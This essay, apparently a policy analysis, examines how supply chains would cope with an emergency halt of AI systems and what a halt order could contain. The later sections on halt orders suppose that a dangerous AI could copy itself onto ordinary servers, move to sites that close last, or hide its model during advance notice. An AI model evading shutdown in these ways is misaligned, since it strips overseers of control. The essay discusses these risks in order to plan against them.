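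Many of the people who once ran the Colonial Pipeline by hand had retired by 2021, and ordinary turnover has the same effect in any company. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only 33% of those who worked the old way remain after five years, and 11% after ten. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some long-retired workers came back to help run machines manually, but a company can't count on that a decade later.

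Researchers have measured the loss of manual skill more carefully in aviation and medicine than in logistics. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and working out what to do next.

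Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The patients were different in the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. If using AI caused even half of the drop, some skills fade within months.

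A new warehouse worker can learn to find shelves and lift boxes in a shift. Those tasks are like controlling the aircraft by hand. Deciding how much to order after a promotion, or which supplier can help at short notice, is more like the thinking the pilots found hard. Only a few dozen people in a retail chain may do that work, so keeping them in practice would cost little compared with keeping thousands of spare pickers.

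If picking from paper lists takes twice as long, a centre with 300 pickers needs 300 more to ship its normal volume. An automated site may have replaced most of its pickers years ago. Office staff, students or soldiers could fill some of the gap, as soldiers did when Britain ran short of tanker drivers in 2021.

Ben Fletcher, chief executive of the trade body Logistics UK, told Robinson that many food and drink businesses train regularly for such disruptions and have manual processes ready. He gave no figures, and one counterexample is the Amazon managers who were still trying to work out a manual method during the 2021 cloud outage. Governments mostly rehearse other emergencies. Britain rehearsed a national power failure in Exercise Mighty Oak in 2023, and North American electricity companies have practised for attacks on the grid every two years since 2011.

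A more useful drill would run one distribution centre from paper for a quiet shift and record how much it ships. If the centre worked at half its usual speed, it would lose half a shift's output, which it could make up in five shifts with 10% spare capacity. A chain that ran this drill at each type of warehouse would have better estimates than any in this account, which rest on assumptions about picking times.

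### Restarting

Microsoft's servers kept failing after engineers restarted them because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. According to Constantin, the company said it had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure. Undoing recent changes, its usual fix, didn't work either because the faulty change was months old. A logistics company that switched everything on at once could have similar trouble with goods. Albert Heijn's shelves kept getting emptier for a day after it began restarting its systems.

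Log-in systems have to be restored first, because staff need them to use everything else. Staff then have to count the stock, because people will have moved goods during the halt without updating the computer, and the ordering rule calculates orders from the computer's records. In the earlier milk example, the shop ordered 140 cartons to reach its target of 500. Suppose that after the halt it has only 40 cartons and the 120 it was expecting never came. It needs 460, but the software will still order 140 until someone corrects both the stock count and the deliveries due.

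Counting the stock in a warehouse with 40,000 bins takes 20 people about 17 hours, or two shifts, at 30 seconds per bin. They could start with essential products and reopen that part of the warehouse sooner. The count does not have to be perfect, because stock records are often wrong anyway. DeHoratius and Raman (2008) found errors in 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records at an American retailer that was operating normally.

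If a shop's computer has stored five days of unsent orders and transmits them all when the connection returns, the distribution centre may send five days' milk in one delivery. It is safer to delete the old orders and calculate one new order from the stock count.

Even correct orders can be too large to fill. If every shop is two days' stock below target, the rule has them all order the missing stock at once, and the first day's orders are three times normal. A distribution centre with 10% spare capacity needs 20 days to deliver the extra stock. If it fills each order in full, some shops get everything they ordered and others get nothing. Capping every shop at 110% of its normal order avoids this, with exceptions for the only shop in a town.

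The order in which warehouses restart matters too. Restarting a robotic grid that has shipped nothing restores its whole output, whereas restarting a warehouse that has been working from paper at half speed restores only half. If the two normally handle equal volumes, the grid should restart first unless the other warehouse supplies medicines. Automatic rerouting needs limits during this period because it can overload the remaining sites one after another, much as Microsoft's servers caused one another to fail. If one of six equal distribution centres fails and the other five take over its shops, each has 20% more to deliver than normal. A second failure raises the increase to 50%.

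Learned forecasts should return last, because the recent sales data will be misleading. If a product that normally sells 100 units a day was out of stock for a week, its 28-day average falls to 75. The four-day target in the earlier example then drops from 466 units to 366, although customers want 400 over those four days. Panic buying has the opposite effect and makes the target too high. Alibaba's correction for empty shelves needs the time when stock ran out, which a shop working on paper may not have recorded.

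Planners can replace sales from the distorted weeks with sales from the same weeks a year earlier, and mark the distorted weeks so that next year's forecast doesn't repeat them. They could also spend two weeks comparing the learned forecast with a simple average before letting it place orders.

### Supplying the people who run the halt

The people who carry out a halt depend on the supplies it disrupts. Engineers have to isolate machines, and inspectors have to check that the machines stay off, perhaps for months. Suppose 20,000 people do this work and each uses 4.1 litres of fuel a day, the British average given earlier. Together they would need 82,000 litres a day, or two to three tanker loads, which is less than a thousandth of what Britain's drivers use. Fuel priority schemes could easily cover them. Making sure their families have food and medicine would be harder, but it is also necessary,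 because an inspector whose child is short of insulin will not stay at work.

Manual fallback relies on telephones, but phone companies now route calls with software that runs on servers. A compute halt that did not exempt those servers would disable the fallback as well. Britain plans to retire its old copper phone network by the end of January 2027, and the digital replacement also needs electricity in the customer's home.

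If a last-resort measure or an ordinary fault cut the power, fuel and phones could fail together. A dispatcher needs a phone to send diesel to a telephone exchange, and the exchange needs the diesel to keep the phone working. When the electricity failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many mobile masts stopped working within hours as their batteries ran down. Stored fuel can prevent this, because an exchange with 72 hours of diesel gives the dispatcher three days to start deliveries from a printed schedule. California already requires mobile companies to have 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of wildfire.

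Shortages also create pressure to end the halt early, so a supply plan is part of enforcing it. On day 7 of the Brazilian truckers' strike, President Michel Temer agreed to cut the price of diesel by 0.46 reais a litre for 60 days. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers about $4.4 million within roughly a day of shutting down, and its chief executive later defended the payment as right for the country. Both gave in within days, and an AI halt would need to last longer than that. Ministers facing empty shelves might restart AI systems before anyone knew whether the systems were safe, even if panic buying had emptied the shelves and restarting would do little to fill them.

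### What lawmakers have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, meaning they could stop the model's training and every copy under their control. One sentence of the bill would have required them to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

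The bill addressed the harm a shutdown can do, which most discussions of halts do not. But the duty was weak. It arose only when the developer was carrying out the shutdown, too late to print a stock list. A developer may also not know that a freight broker's software depends on its model. And the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from one of those, so it would not have applied to an ordinary demand forecaster or a supermarket's stock records.

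Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee proposed a weaker bill, which would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but would not require them to have that ability.

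The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stop them safely. Druzin and colleagues question how well such mechanisms would work in practice. The rule also covers only stopping one system at a time, not how a government could stop thousands of them while keeping food moving.

Proposals for wider powers concentrate on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored sites. Most retailers could run their demand forecasts on less computing power than that. Barnett and colleagues, at the same institute, also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. The moratorium would leave existing logistics software running, but it would not stop a dangerous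 system that was already operating.

The US government's order of June 2026 relied on export controls, which shows that officials can act without a dedicated shutdown law. An order improvised this way is unlikely to include a plan for supplies.

### What a halt order could contain

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technical tools a halt would need. They judged that authorities could already restrict AI across a whole data centre, but that methods for controlling individual workloads through software or special chip features lacked even working prototypes. An emergency order may therefore have to restrict whole data centres even where its drafters would prefer to target particular workloads, and its terms should not depend on tools that do not exist yet.

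Exempting narrow logistics models from a halt could shelter a dangerous system. A company could label a large model as a forecasting tool, or use exempt machines for forbidden work. Officials could reduce this risk by exempting only models that run on ordinary processors. Most demand forecasters run fast enough on these, but the most capable general-purpose models do not. A government that still distrusted the exemption could refuse it without emptying many shelves, because shops can replace most learned forecasts with simple ones. There is a stronger case for exempting warehouse robots that rely on learned vision, but some of them carry small AI chips, which would complicate a rule based on ordinary processors.

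**Keeping ordinary servers running.** This term matters most because, without it, a machine-learning halt becomes a compute halt. A dangerous AI might, however, have copied itself onto ordinary servers. Officials could therefore leave essential servers on but block all their connections except those between listed companies. They would need a register, prepared in advance, of the machines that run food, fuel, medicine and telephone systems. Such a register is difficult to make for a shared cloud, where one machine may serve many customers. If investigators found the AI on the essential servers, officials would have to turn those off too, and companies would need their paper lists.

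**Staging the shutdown.** An order could stop AI chips immediately and give mixed sites a few days to move essential software elsewhere. An AI could move to whichever sites close last, so officials could cut the links between those sites and the AI clusters at once and shut off the sites' power later. Alternatively, officials could stop everything for two days, then restart essential servers after checking them. A product with three days of stock would last those two days unless demand rose by more than half. Fresh food and blood platelets have less time, so their suppliers would need to restart first.

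Advance notice of a halt gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives a dangerous system, or the people running it, time to copy or hide the model. A government could warn only a few large companies in confidence, though the secret would probably not last long. It would be better to make preparation routine. If a distribution centre prints its stock list every night, its staff will have a list no more than a day old when a halt comes without warning.

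**Waiving rules on labels and driving hours.** When the war in Ukraine made sunflower oil scarce in 2022, British food safety authorities accepted rapeseed oil in some products that still listed sunflower oil on the label. During the Colonial shutdown, the US government let fuel drivers in 17 states and Washington, D.C., exceed their usual hours. A wrong label can kill someone with an allergy, and tired drivers are more likely to crash. Officials can limit label waivers to low-risk substitutions and require a notice on the shelf. They can allow one or two extra driving hours for essential loads while keeping the nightly rest period. Each waiver should have an expiry date, so that companies have to return to the normal rules once their systems are running again.
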